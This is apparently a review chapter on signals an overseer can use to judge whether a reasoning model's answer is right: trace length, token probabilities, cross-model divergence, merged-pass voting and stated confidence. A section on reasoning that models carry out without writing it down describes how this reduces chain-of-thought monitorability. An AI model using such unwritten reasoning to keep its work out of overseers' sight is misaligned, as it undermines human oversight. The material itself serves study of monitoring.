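Length requires no token probabilities. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested it on ten datasets with six reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5. Averaged over datasets, ranking answers from the shortest trace to the longest gave an AUROC within 0.03 of that of verbalized confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of length averaged 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA. For the four 32-billion-parameter models, putting length and verbalized confidence on a common scale and adding them gave the best ranking in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

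Longer traces are more often wrong partly because hard problems take more steps and produce more errors, but length also reflects how badly a particular attempt is going. On 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had graded by difficulty, the traces behind right answers got longer as difficulty rose, but length still ranked answers better than chance among problems of the same grade. GPT-4o's grades are coarse, so Mallappa's comparison within single problems is stronger evidence. In that comparison, the shorter trace was more likely to be right.

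A training artifact could produce the same pattern. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides the training signal for each answer by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a corrected version that omits this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the corrected version. The effect therefore doesn't require the artifact, though both increases are small.

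Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes length informative. Althoubi disputes this with results from eight configurations of six models, two of which ran both with and without reasoning. On MATH-500, the AUROC of length averaged 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The type of question mattered more. AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where the amount of work varies widely, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. This accounts for much of the disagreement, because Devic and colleagues mainly used knowledge and multiple-choice questions.

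Even where trace length predicts errors well on average, it can't establish whether a particular answer is wrong. *U-Space* (2026) compared traces from three models on four benchmarks and found that the median trace with a wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median trace with a right one. The two groups' lengths still overlapped substantially, which means that many long traces end in right answers.

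### Looking for more than length

Words such as "maybe" and "wait" appear to add little to trace length as a signal of error. They tend to occur where the model's next-token distribution is spread out. Devic and colleagues found that counting the 50 most uncertain tokens gave OpenThinker2-32B an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for length. The probability of the whole sequence reached 0.744, so full access to token probabilities improved on length by less than 0.02. Althoubi counted hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 and found an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after controlling for length, because the hedges had predicted errors through being more numerous in longer traces.

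A second model offers information that one model's probabilities can't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, run another model over the finished trace and compare the two models' next-token distributions, P and Q, at every position. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

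A token is divergent if this value exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each model family using 100 training problems. The confidence is 0.95 − 0.09m, where m is the number of divergent tokens, and it stays at 0.05 for ten or more. A variant instead raises the trace's average token probability to the power m + 4. If the average is 0.9, the confidence is 0.66 with no divergent tokens and 0.23 with ten.

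Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the count alone had an average AUROC of 0.753 and the variant 0.808, compared with 0.727 for average token probability. ECE fell from 0.424 for average token probability to 0.130 for the count. The samples were again balanced between right and wrong answers, which makes ECE look better, so the improvement in AUROC is the stronger result. The method also works without the original model's probabilities. When two small Qwen2.5 models were run on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, their divergent-token count had an average AUROC of 0.73 for the larger model's answers.

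Because the count might be another proxy for length, Li, Liu and colleagues divided it by trace length. Accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from about 98% in the tenth of traces with the lowest ratio to about 50% in the tenth with the highest. This is encouraging, but division is a weaker control than regression. Althoubi's hedging words still had an AUROC of 0.611 after division by length, but no predictive value after the regression. The check also used Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model. Unless someone refits the cutoff of ten divergent tokens, it would probably give both right and wrong answers the minimum confidence in traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

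Other researchers keep the order of the confidence values and learn from the shape of the curve. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) summarize several uncertainty measures by their slope, how closely they follow a straight line, and their averages early, midway and late in the trace. A simple classifier then predicts whether the answer is right. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in right traces. On GSM8K, AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models of at most 8 billion parameters. Of the two reasoning models, the classifier beat a simple average for a small DeepSeek model (0.786 against 0.703) but not for a small Qwen3 (0.727 against 0.728). The best result using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801, which suggests that an overseer could stop some failing traces early. But 300 tokens may be most of the trace for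 models that answer a grade-school problem in a few hundred tokens.

Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last 2,048 confidence values of each trace, without giving it the question or the text. They found that the most informative values were near the end of the trace. With 128 traces per question, weighting votes by the network's score raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. These gains are small, and they did not compare the network with length alone. They padded shorter traces at the front, so the network may be able to infer length from where the values begin.

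An overseer should therefore treat length as the baseline that any score from token probabilities has to beat. DeepConf's score did not beat it in the one small model, and the curve-based methods have not yet been compared with it. Divergent-token counting has the strongest case for adding information beyond length, but it requires running at least one more model over every trace.

### When length misleads

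Trace length is informative only when a model's progress on the problem determines how much it writes. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) lists several other influences on length, including training that favors short reasoning, adjustable reasoning-effort settings and prompts that ask for brevity. Any of these can make an existing length threshold wrong.

Suppose an overseer has learned that answers with traces under 5,000 tokens are right 97% of the time. With the earlier payoffs, accepting such an answer gains 3.28 units on average and checking it gains 2.88, so the overseer accepts it. The operator then lowers the reasoning effort. Every trace now stays under 5,000 tokens, and accuracy drops to 85%. Accepting now gains 0.4 units on average and checking would gain 2.4, but an overseer following the same rule still accepts every answer. The ranking of traces by length may stay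 the same if they all shrink in proportion, but it deteriorates if brevity training shortens the traces for hard questions most.

If a fixed budget makes every trace fill the same number of tokens, length carries no information. A maximum length preserves the differences among shorter traces but erases them among those it cuts off. In Mallappa's data, 17.7% of MATH500 traces reached the 8,192-token limit without finishing. Reaching a limit is a useful warning, but lower limits made the majority vote much worse because they removed long traces that would have ended in right answers.

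Changing the subject matter can also make length less reliable. In all eight of Althoubi's models, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. Devic and colleagues found that length is less reliable on very hard questions too, where accuracy is low. An overseer should therefore compare a trace only with others from the same model, at the same effort setting and on similar questions, and collect newly marked answers whenever one of these changes.

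Scores from token probabilities need the same precautions. *U-Space* lengthened traces with material that should not have changed the model's certainty, but the uncertainty estimates still changed. Some rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the tokens.

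## What is lost when reasoning is withheld, unwritten or merged from several passes

The scores in the previous section all require a complete trace from a single attempt. Many commercial services withhold that trace. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some systems run many attempts and return one combined answer.

How much an overseer loses in each case depends on their access. An outside customer sees only what the provider's interface returns. An auditor who has an agreement with the developer can also see full traces and token probabilities. The developer can also read the model's activations, rerun the model at any setting and log every intermediate result. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has much the same access as a developer, which is why so much of the evidence on traces comes from open models.

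### Withheld traces and probabilities

Interfaces that return token probabilities give them as logarithms, usually with the values for a few alternative tokens at the same position. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), which is mainly about models that grade text, lists the closed models that still return token probabilities.

| Model | Release | Token probabilities | Most alternatives per token |
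|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | in some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | in some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | no | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | no | – |
| All Claude models | – | no | – |

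Google stopped offering token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. OpenAI left them out of GPT-5, then brought them back in a reduced form. This information comes from a list dated September 2026, but the newest model on it is GPT-5.4, so customers of GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 need to check what those models' interfaces return.

The cut from 20 alternatives to 5 matters most for questions the model answers immediately. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, the customer sees values for at most five letters and knows only that each missing letter is no more likely than the fifth alternative. The cut hardly matters after a long trace, because one letter then has nearly all the probability.

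Full traces are even harder to get. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave customers only a summary of the reasoning. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in a 2026 article on GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI has hidden most of the trace from users since o1, its first reasoning model. Because a summary is a new text, it need not be longer when the trace is longer, and it can leave out an answer that the model considered and dropped. Customers also can't run a second model over a trace they don't have, so they can't count the tokens on which two models diverge.

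Hiding the trace, though, harms uncertainty estimates less than it might seem. If the provider still returns token probabilities, the customer gets them only for the visible answer, and losing those too matters little on questions that need long reasoning. Probabilities from inside the trace would be more useful, but in Devic and colleagues' tests they added little to trace length alone, which customers can often still see. For example, Wang and colleagues print a reply from OpenAI's o4-mini in which the field for token probabilities is empty, but the billing record lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning.

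Customers have to trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens. Providers charge for these tokens, so they have a reason to overstate the count, which would also distort any threshold based on reasoning length. To check the count, Wang and colleagues built a small language model that estimates it from the question and the final answer. In one setting, 63.8% of its estimates fell within a third of the true count, while none of the methods they compared it with reached 50%. They trained and tested it on traces from DeepSeek models, whose real lengths were known. Using it on a closed model would require the provider to release sample traces.

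The tool could reveal heavy padding across many requests, but its estimates can't replace the token count as an uncertainty signal. Its errors are too large, since on some benchmarks the typical wrong trace is only about a third longer than the typical right one. It also uses only the question and the answer, so two attempts that give the same answer in the same words get the same estimate, even if one reached it directly and the other included 10,000 tokens of detours.

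An outside customer therefore still has verbalized confidence, the token count where the provider reports one, and sampling consistency. Consistency is the most expensive to measure. Ten attempts at the ship question would use about 29,500 output tokens, and the customer would pay for all of them but could read only about 3,300. An auditor can also see the trace and its probabilities, and can check the reported counts against the actual text. The developer loses none of these signals, since the reasoning is withheld only at the interface.

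### Reasoning that the model never writes

An auditor with the full trace can still miss reasoning that took place inside the network. A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a stack of transformer blocks, each of which combines information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. The number of blocks is fixed, so the model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before producing each token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can use that text as input when it runs through the blocks again for the next token.

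A model can do without some of this text if training teaches it to do more computation in each pass through its blocks, or if its design sends each token through more blocks. A looped transformer takes the second approach, sending its intermediate numbers through the same blocks more than once before it produces a token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 blocks. The output of block 22 goes back into block 1 for a second pass, so each token passes through 44 blocks while the model stores the parameters of only 22. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192. If each step of a calculation took one block, Nanbeige could do 44 steps in a row without writing anything, instead of 22.

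Looping seems to help with the kind of work that traces also help with. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka summarizes, found that reusing blocks barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems. He also describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose operator can choose the number of loops. Its scores on a test of everyday inference leveled off after about eight loops, while its scores on grade-school mathematics and programming benefited from more.

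*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracked how well models could reason without writing out their steps before they were released. The tests used mathematics problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems of up to about 6 minutes.

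Both figures estimate difficulty, not the time the model took. They also describe what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but Raschka stresses that GPT-6 Astra is still a reasoning model and still produces traces. The 40-minute figure therefore indicates how much reasoning could be missing from a trace, but an ordinary trace may omit much less.

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, news reports described it as a looped transformer. Raschka thinks this is likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. He quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth is unlikely to be the main reason for a jump from 6 minutes to 40, and better training probably accounts for much of it.

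Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The LessWrong author draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning. Pre-training reduces perplexity, so unwritten reasoning should keep improving as developers build better base models, even if nobody aims for it.

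The open reasoning models tested in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) still rely on their written reasoning for most of their work on hard problems. When the experiments replaced the trace with meaningless filler and forced the model to answer at once, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points in four models. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME problems and 69 on the 2025 ones. Larger models solved more MATH-500 problems without the trace, but they also solved harder problems with it, so the share of problems that depended on it stayed about the same.

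Leaving reasoning unwritten can also make some uncertainty signals more informative. Suppose a model works out the counting problem internally and writes only the total. With no trace, the answer-token probabilities again reflect all the uncertainty about the answer. If the model leans toward 204 with a probability of 0.6, the answer-token probability is also 0.6, though it can still be badly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argued that models can't foresee their answers to hard problems before reasoning. The more problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, the fewer this applies to, and the more an overseer might learn from a probability measured before the trace begins.

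Uncertainty is harder to detect when a model settles on an answer internally and then writes a trace anyway. Suppose the model first mentions the answer 204 in its third sentence, with a probability of 0.6, and spends the rest of the trace confirming it. The final answer and most of the later mentions have a probability of 0.99. The probability at the first mention is the informative one, and an overseer can find it only with the probabilities of the whole trace. But if the model chose between two formulas in its first sentence, and the chosen formula leads inevitably to 204, the uncertainty appears in the probability of the word that named the formula rather than at the first mention of 204.

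Trace length also becomes a less useful signal of uncertainty. If a model can solve both a 5-minute problem and a 35-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, its traces for the two may be equally short, although the harder one leaves more room for error. Length thresholds won't carry over between models. Raschka points out that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, and that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. He thinks shorter traces mostly show that a model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

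Some looped designs vary the number of passes for each token, for example by stopping once another pass barely changes the next-token probabilities. The number of passes then measures effort much as trace length does and could substitute for it, though a developer would have to test whether it predicts errors. Nanbeige always uses two passes, and the released code for Ouro always runs all four, even though the design allows a token to stop earlier, so the number provides no information in either case.

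Outside customers can't see any of this internal work. They can still use verbalized confidence, sampling consistency and, where the interface returns it, the answer-token probability, but the reported token count no longer covers all the reasoning. An auditor can check where the answer first appears in the trace. If the agreement also allows new runs, the auditor can erase the trace, as in *Ceiling of a Task*, to test whether the model needed it for a given kind of question. Only the developer can count passes or train probes on the activations between them.

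### One answer from many passes

Merged-pass inference runs a model several times on one question and combines the results into a single answer, as DeepConf does with a filtered vote over hundreds of traces. This can be more accurate than a single attempt, but it also makes repeated answers agree without making the model any surer.

Take a question with two possible answers, and a model whose single passes give A 60% of the time and B 40%. The system runs an odd number of passes, n, and returns the majority answer. If the passes are independent, the chance that it returns A is

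P(A wins) = Σₖ C(n, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n passes give A. With three passes, A wins if all three choose it (0.216) or exactly two do (0.432), which adds up to about 65%. The table follows this to larger votes and shows what an overseer would see when calling the system repeatedly.

| Passes merged in each call | Call returns A | Two calls agree | Ten calls all return A |
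|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 79% | 66% | 9% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% | 81% |

The underlying split is 60 to 40 in every row. When each call merges 101 passes, a model that gives B in two out of five passes will usually return A in all ten calls, which an overseer would normally take as strong agreement. A model with a 55% majority for A would return ten identical A's about 18% of the time, and one with a 70% majority would do so almost always. Ten calls therefore can't distinguish a model that gives A in 70% of passes from one that gives it in 99%.

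If B is the correct answer, a single pass is right 40% of the time, but a merged call with 101 passes is right only 2% of the time. Agreement between two calls rises from 52% to 96% as accuracy falls. Merging amplifies the model's most common answer, so it raises accuracy on questions where that answer is correct and lowers it on the rest.

An overseer who treats the agreement rate as the probability that an answer is right can accept answers that should be checked. Suppose merged answers to questions with this kind of split are right 70% of the time. Repeated calls agree with A about 98% of the time, which is above the acceptance threshold of 0.95, so the overseer accepts each answer. With the earlier payoffs, this loses an average of 3.2 units per answer, while checking each one would gain an average of 1.8.

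In principle, an overseer who knows the number of passes and the voting rule can recover the single-pass share from the merged one. With two possible answers, each merged share corresponds to exactly one single-pass share, so a merged share of 98% from a vote of 101 passes implies a single-pass share of about 60%. Merging also keeps the questions in the same order, since a higher single-pass share always gives a higher merged share. In practice, the merged shares cluster just below 100%, and telling 98% from 99.9% takes hundreds of calls, each with 101 passes.

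The token probabilities of the final text don't reveal the split either. Some systems have a last pass read all the candidate answers and write the final one. If c stands for the whole set of candidates, the chance that the system returns answer a is

P(a | q) = Σ over all possible c of P(c | q) · P(a | q, c)

This has the same form as the sum over traces, with the candidates in place of the trace. The probability attached to the final text is the last factor, which measures how predictable the merging step is once its input is fixed. A merging pass might give A a probability of 0.99 whether its input contains nine A's and six B's or fifteen A's. If ordinary code counts the votes instead, and the system returns the text of one winning attempt, the probabilities describe that attempt given its own trace. A system that returns only the winning letter may have no token probabilities to report.

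Merging several passes also changes what a token count means. If the provider adds up the tokens from all passes, the total mostly reflects how long the model tends to reason about that question, and differences between smooth and troubled attempts average out. The total may be more informative when a system stops early. DeepConf's online version, for example, stops once its traces largely agree, so an unusually high total can mean that the attempts disagreed. It can also mean that each attempt was long, and a customer who sees only the total can't tell which.

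A merging step that sees the candidate answers could report how they split, but an outside customer can't check whether its stated confidence reflects that split. If the interface lets customers turn merging off, they can sample single passes themselves. Otherwise they have little reason to read agreement between calls as confidence, and they may not know that merging takes place, since they get one answer either way. An auditor should ask for the individual answers from before the merge. With a vote of 101 passes, the answers from one call can be used to estimate the share of single passes that give a particular answer, with a standard error of about 0.05. The developer's system has already computed these answers, so passing the vote count to the overseer would take no additional model runs.

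## How well stated confidence tracks correctness

Overseers can still ask a model to state its confidence when the provider hides the reasoning trace and token probabilities. How well that stated confidence tracks correctness depends on the model, the questions and how the overseer asks.

### Ways of asking

A simple prompt asks for everything in one response:

> Solve the problem. On the last line, write your answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is right.

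The overseer can also ask for a category instead of a number. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used ten categories, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Calibration was generally worse when the models gave a plain number instead. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, ECE on the trivia set TriviaQA was 0.042 with categories and 0.184 with plain numbers. The plain numbers were too high, but they ranked answers at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.806 compared with 0.782 for categories.

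Categories are too coarse for some decisions. The earlier threshold of 0.95 for accepting an answer falls in the middle of the top category, "almost certain", so an overseer who sees only that label can't tell whether the answer meets the threshold.

An overseer can ask for a model's confidence in the same response as its answer or in a second turn. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. On AIME problems, asking in a second turn lowered the ECE of the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B from 0.752 to 0.289. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the ECE of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.324 to 0.551. An overseer who changes the format therefore has to measure calibration again.

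In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning from a model's first attempt to a fresh session of the same model and asked for a new confidence rating but not a new answer. When the prompt told the model to look for flaws in the reasoning, calibration improved in DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 0.9 and 0.95 nearly doubled. Other prompt changes, such as asking for step-by-step work or several guesses, made little difference on average in these reasoning models.

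### Better than before, still overconfident

The two largest comparisons from 2025 seem to disagree. Yoon and colleagues concluded that reasoning models express their confidence better, while Mei and colleagues concluded that they are typically overconfident.

| | Yoon and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini |
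| Compared with | Non-reasoning counterparts | Perfect calibration |
| Questions | Two trivia sets; mathematical and other questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA | ARC-Challenge, MMLU, StrategyQA, GPQA, SimpleQA |
| Measures | ECE, Brier score, AUROC | ECE and the largest gap in any bin |
| Main result | Better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons | Confidence often above 85%, even in wrong answers |

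Most of the disagreement comes from whether the test is that a reasoning model is less overconfident than its non-reasoning counterpart or that it isn't overconfident at all. Yoon and colleagues' data show both an improvement and remaining overconfidence. On NonambigQA, their harder trivia set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.195, which is still high but clearly better than the 0.297 for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B, with similar accuracy (49% and 52%). On TriviaQA, the reasoning model rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

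Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues found the model overconfident there and on other hard questions. Zeng and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.324 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.515 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

An invented example shows how much such an improvement helps. Suppose an older and a newer model each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. The older model always states 97%. The newer one states 97% for 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 65% for the other 40, of which 8 are right. ECE falls from 0.47 to 0.34, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.74. An overseer who trusts the stated numbers loses 800 units with the older model and 200 with the newer one. If the overseer replaces each stated number with the measured success rate of answers given that number, the overseer gains 100 units with the older model and 108 with the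 newer one. In this example, correcting the numbers helps much more than switching models.

A model's accuracy also affects how overconfident it looks. A model that always states about 90% confidence has an ECE close to zero on a test where it gets 90% right and about 0.55 on one where it gets 35% right. Mei and colleagues' models came close to this pattern. They appeared well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where they were right more than 90% of the time, but not on SimpleQA, where they were right less than 40% of the time. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was almost exactly −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four models. Good calibration on an easy test may therefore only mean that the model's usual stated confidence happens to match its accuracy there.

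The count of 33 out of 36 should be 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a higher ECE than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). The published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode are identical to three decimals on all six question sets, probably because of a copying error. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on those rows, because Qwen3's reasoning mode also beat its ordinary mode in a separate run that used verbal categories without numbers.

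In the three exceptions Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. They explain that these models mostly stated 95% confidence, but dropped to 85% when the answer they had worked out was not among the options. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, but an overseer would still benefit from it, since a result that matches none of the options is good evidence of an error.

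### What longer reasoning does to the number

Reasoning hardly changes accuracy on trivia, so trivia questions help separate its effect on confidence from its effect on answers. Yoon and colleagues cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length and had the model give an answer and state its confidence at each cut. Calibration improved steadily along the traces of reasoning models, but not along those of non-reasoning models.

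They then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for its confidence again. Removing its backtracking and the alternatives it had considered raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no trace (0.150). Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges therefore seem to lower the model's stated confidence without helping it separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

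A model's stated confidence can become more reliable without reasoning training. When Yoon and colleagues prompted the non-reasoning GLM-4 with three example traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions from five datasets while controlling how long it reasoned. They cut its reasoning off at a set number of tokens and added "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early. With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and to about 0.88 with the longest budgets.

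Given enough tokens, stated confidence matched semantic entropy, which samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. When each method used about 220 tokens, stated confidence was close to semantic entropy on factual questions (0.84 against 0.89) but well behind on mathematics (0.73 against 0.86), where it needed about 3,500 tokens to catch up.

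The two AUROC values describe different sets of errors. Podolak and Verma drew the ten answers without any reasoning, and the most common one was right only 37% of the time, compared with 55% for the answers that came with a stated confidence at the same token budget. The experiment also doesn't show that one stated confidence predicts correctness as well as agreement among ten attempts that each include reasoning. Although the ranking improved greatly, average confidence in wrong answers fell only to about 80%.

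In a further test, GPT-4o-mini read only the trace and predicted which answer R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would give. The uncertainty of its predictions identified wrong answers almost as well as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's own stated confidence did (0.841 against 0.851). Podolak and Verma take this as evidence that the stated number summarizes the alternatives in the trace. That is plausible, but the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57. GPT-4o-mini was also given a list of options that always included the correct answer, which may have helped it.

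More reasoning doesn't improve calibration indefinitely. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to completed traces and found no reliable improvement. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and found that the effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning produced more right answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, while ECE rose by much more.

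Mei and colleagues base their conclusion that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident largely on the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is always zero, so expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average stated confidence, which rose with deeper reasoning by 7 percentage points in o3-mini and 2 in Claude. This is a danger on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer can't work it out by thinking longer. But an overseer can't tell in advance which questions a model will get wrong at every effort level. Across all questions and both models, they found that deeper reasoning improved calibration on average.

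Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a moderate amount of reasoning can make calibration worse than either no reasoning or a lot of it. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, and set four reasoning budgets only by changing the prompt, from "answer directly" to a full solution with several approaches. Only 42% of responses contained a usable answer and confidence. They report an expected calibration error of 0.044 for direct answers, then 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 as the budget grows.

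These ECE values can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence:

Σ over bins of (share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence| ≥ |overall accuracy − overall average confidence|

Hiremath and Hiremath report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.493, 0.249, 0.336 and 0.245 at the four budgets, from smallest to largest. ECE at the largest budget must therefore be at least 0.245. Between the smallest and largest budgets, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. Overconfidence halved, though not steadily, but with so few questions this is weak evidence in either direction.

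These experiments are consistent with the earlier finding that long traces tend to end in wrong answers. When Zeng and colleagues let trace length vary naturally on science questions, longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. Calibration stayed roughly constant up to 10,000 tokens, and beyond that ECE rose modestly in the smaller models. Hard questions lead to longer traces and lower stated confidence, whereas extending the reasoning on a given question can give the model more alternatives to weigh.

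### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models by distillation, which uses traces written by a stronger model, by reinforcement learning, or often by both. Zeng and colleagues compared models at each stage. Skywork-32B is especially useful because its developers made it by adding reinforcement learning on mathematics to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

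| Model | Training | AIME | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | no reasoning training | 9.7%, 0.752 | 39.4%, 0.411 | 5.3%, 0.623 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 65.7%, 0.240 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 7.3%, 0.702 |
| Skywork-32B | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 51.3%, 0.183 | 63.6%, 0.174 | 6.8%, 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no reasoning training | 23.0%, 0.570 | 48.5%, 0.354 | 21.4%, 0.515 |
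| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning | 68.0%, 0.136 | 68.7%, 0.082 | 29.7%, 0.324 |

On AIME and GPQA, distillation lowered ECE and reinforcement learning lowered it further. Much of the first drop comes from higher accuracy. Higher accuracy can't explain the second drop on AIME, because Skywork-32B got fewer problems right than the model it started from. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.813 to 0.928. ECE fell on GPQA's science questions even though the reinforcement learning had used mathematics.

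On factual questions the results were different, as distillation raised ECE on SimpleQA and reinforcement learning only brought it back to its original level. All three 32-billion-parameter models had an AUROC of about 0.61 there, so reasoning training did not improve how well their stated confidence distinguished correct answers from errors. Only DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, was clearly better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart.

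After reasoning training, models also rarely declined to answer, which removed a useful signal. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, while the distilled model declined 76 and Skywork-32B 63. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only over attempted questions, which favors a model that skips the ones it would get wrong. On questions that all three models attempted, the ECE values were much closer, at 0.591, 0.640 and 0.600. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the distilled model was right 3.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of roughly 75%. On those questions, an overseer would usually see a wrong answer given with fairly high confidence, where Qwen2.5-32B would have declined to answer.

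### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

The most regular public figures for leading models come from a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, which *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced. The company Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, prompts every model for an answer and a confidence. It reports a variant of ECE in percentage points:

Calibration error = √( Σ over bins of (share of answers) × (accuracy − average confidence)² )

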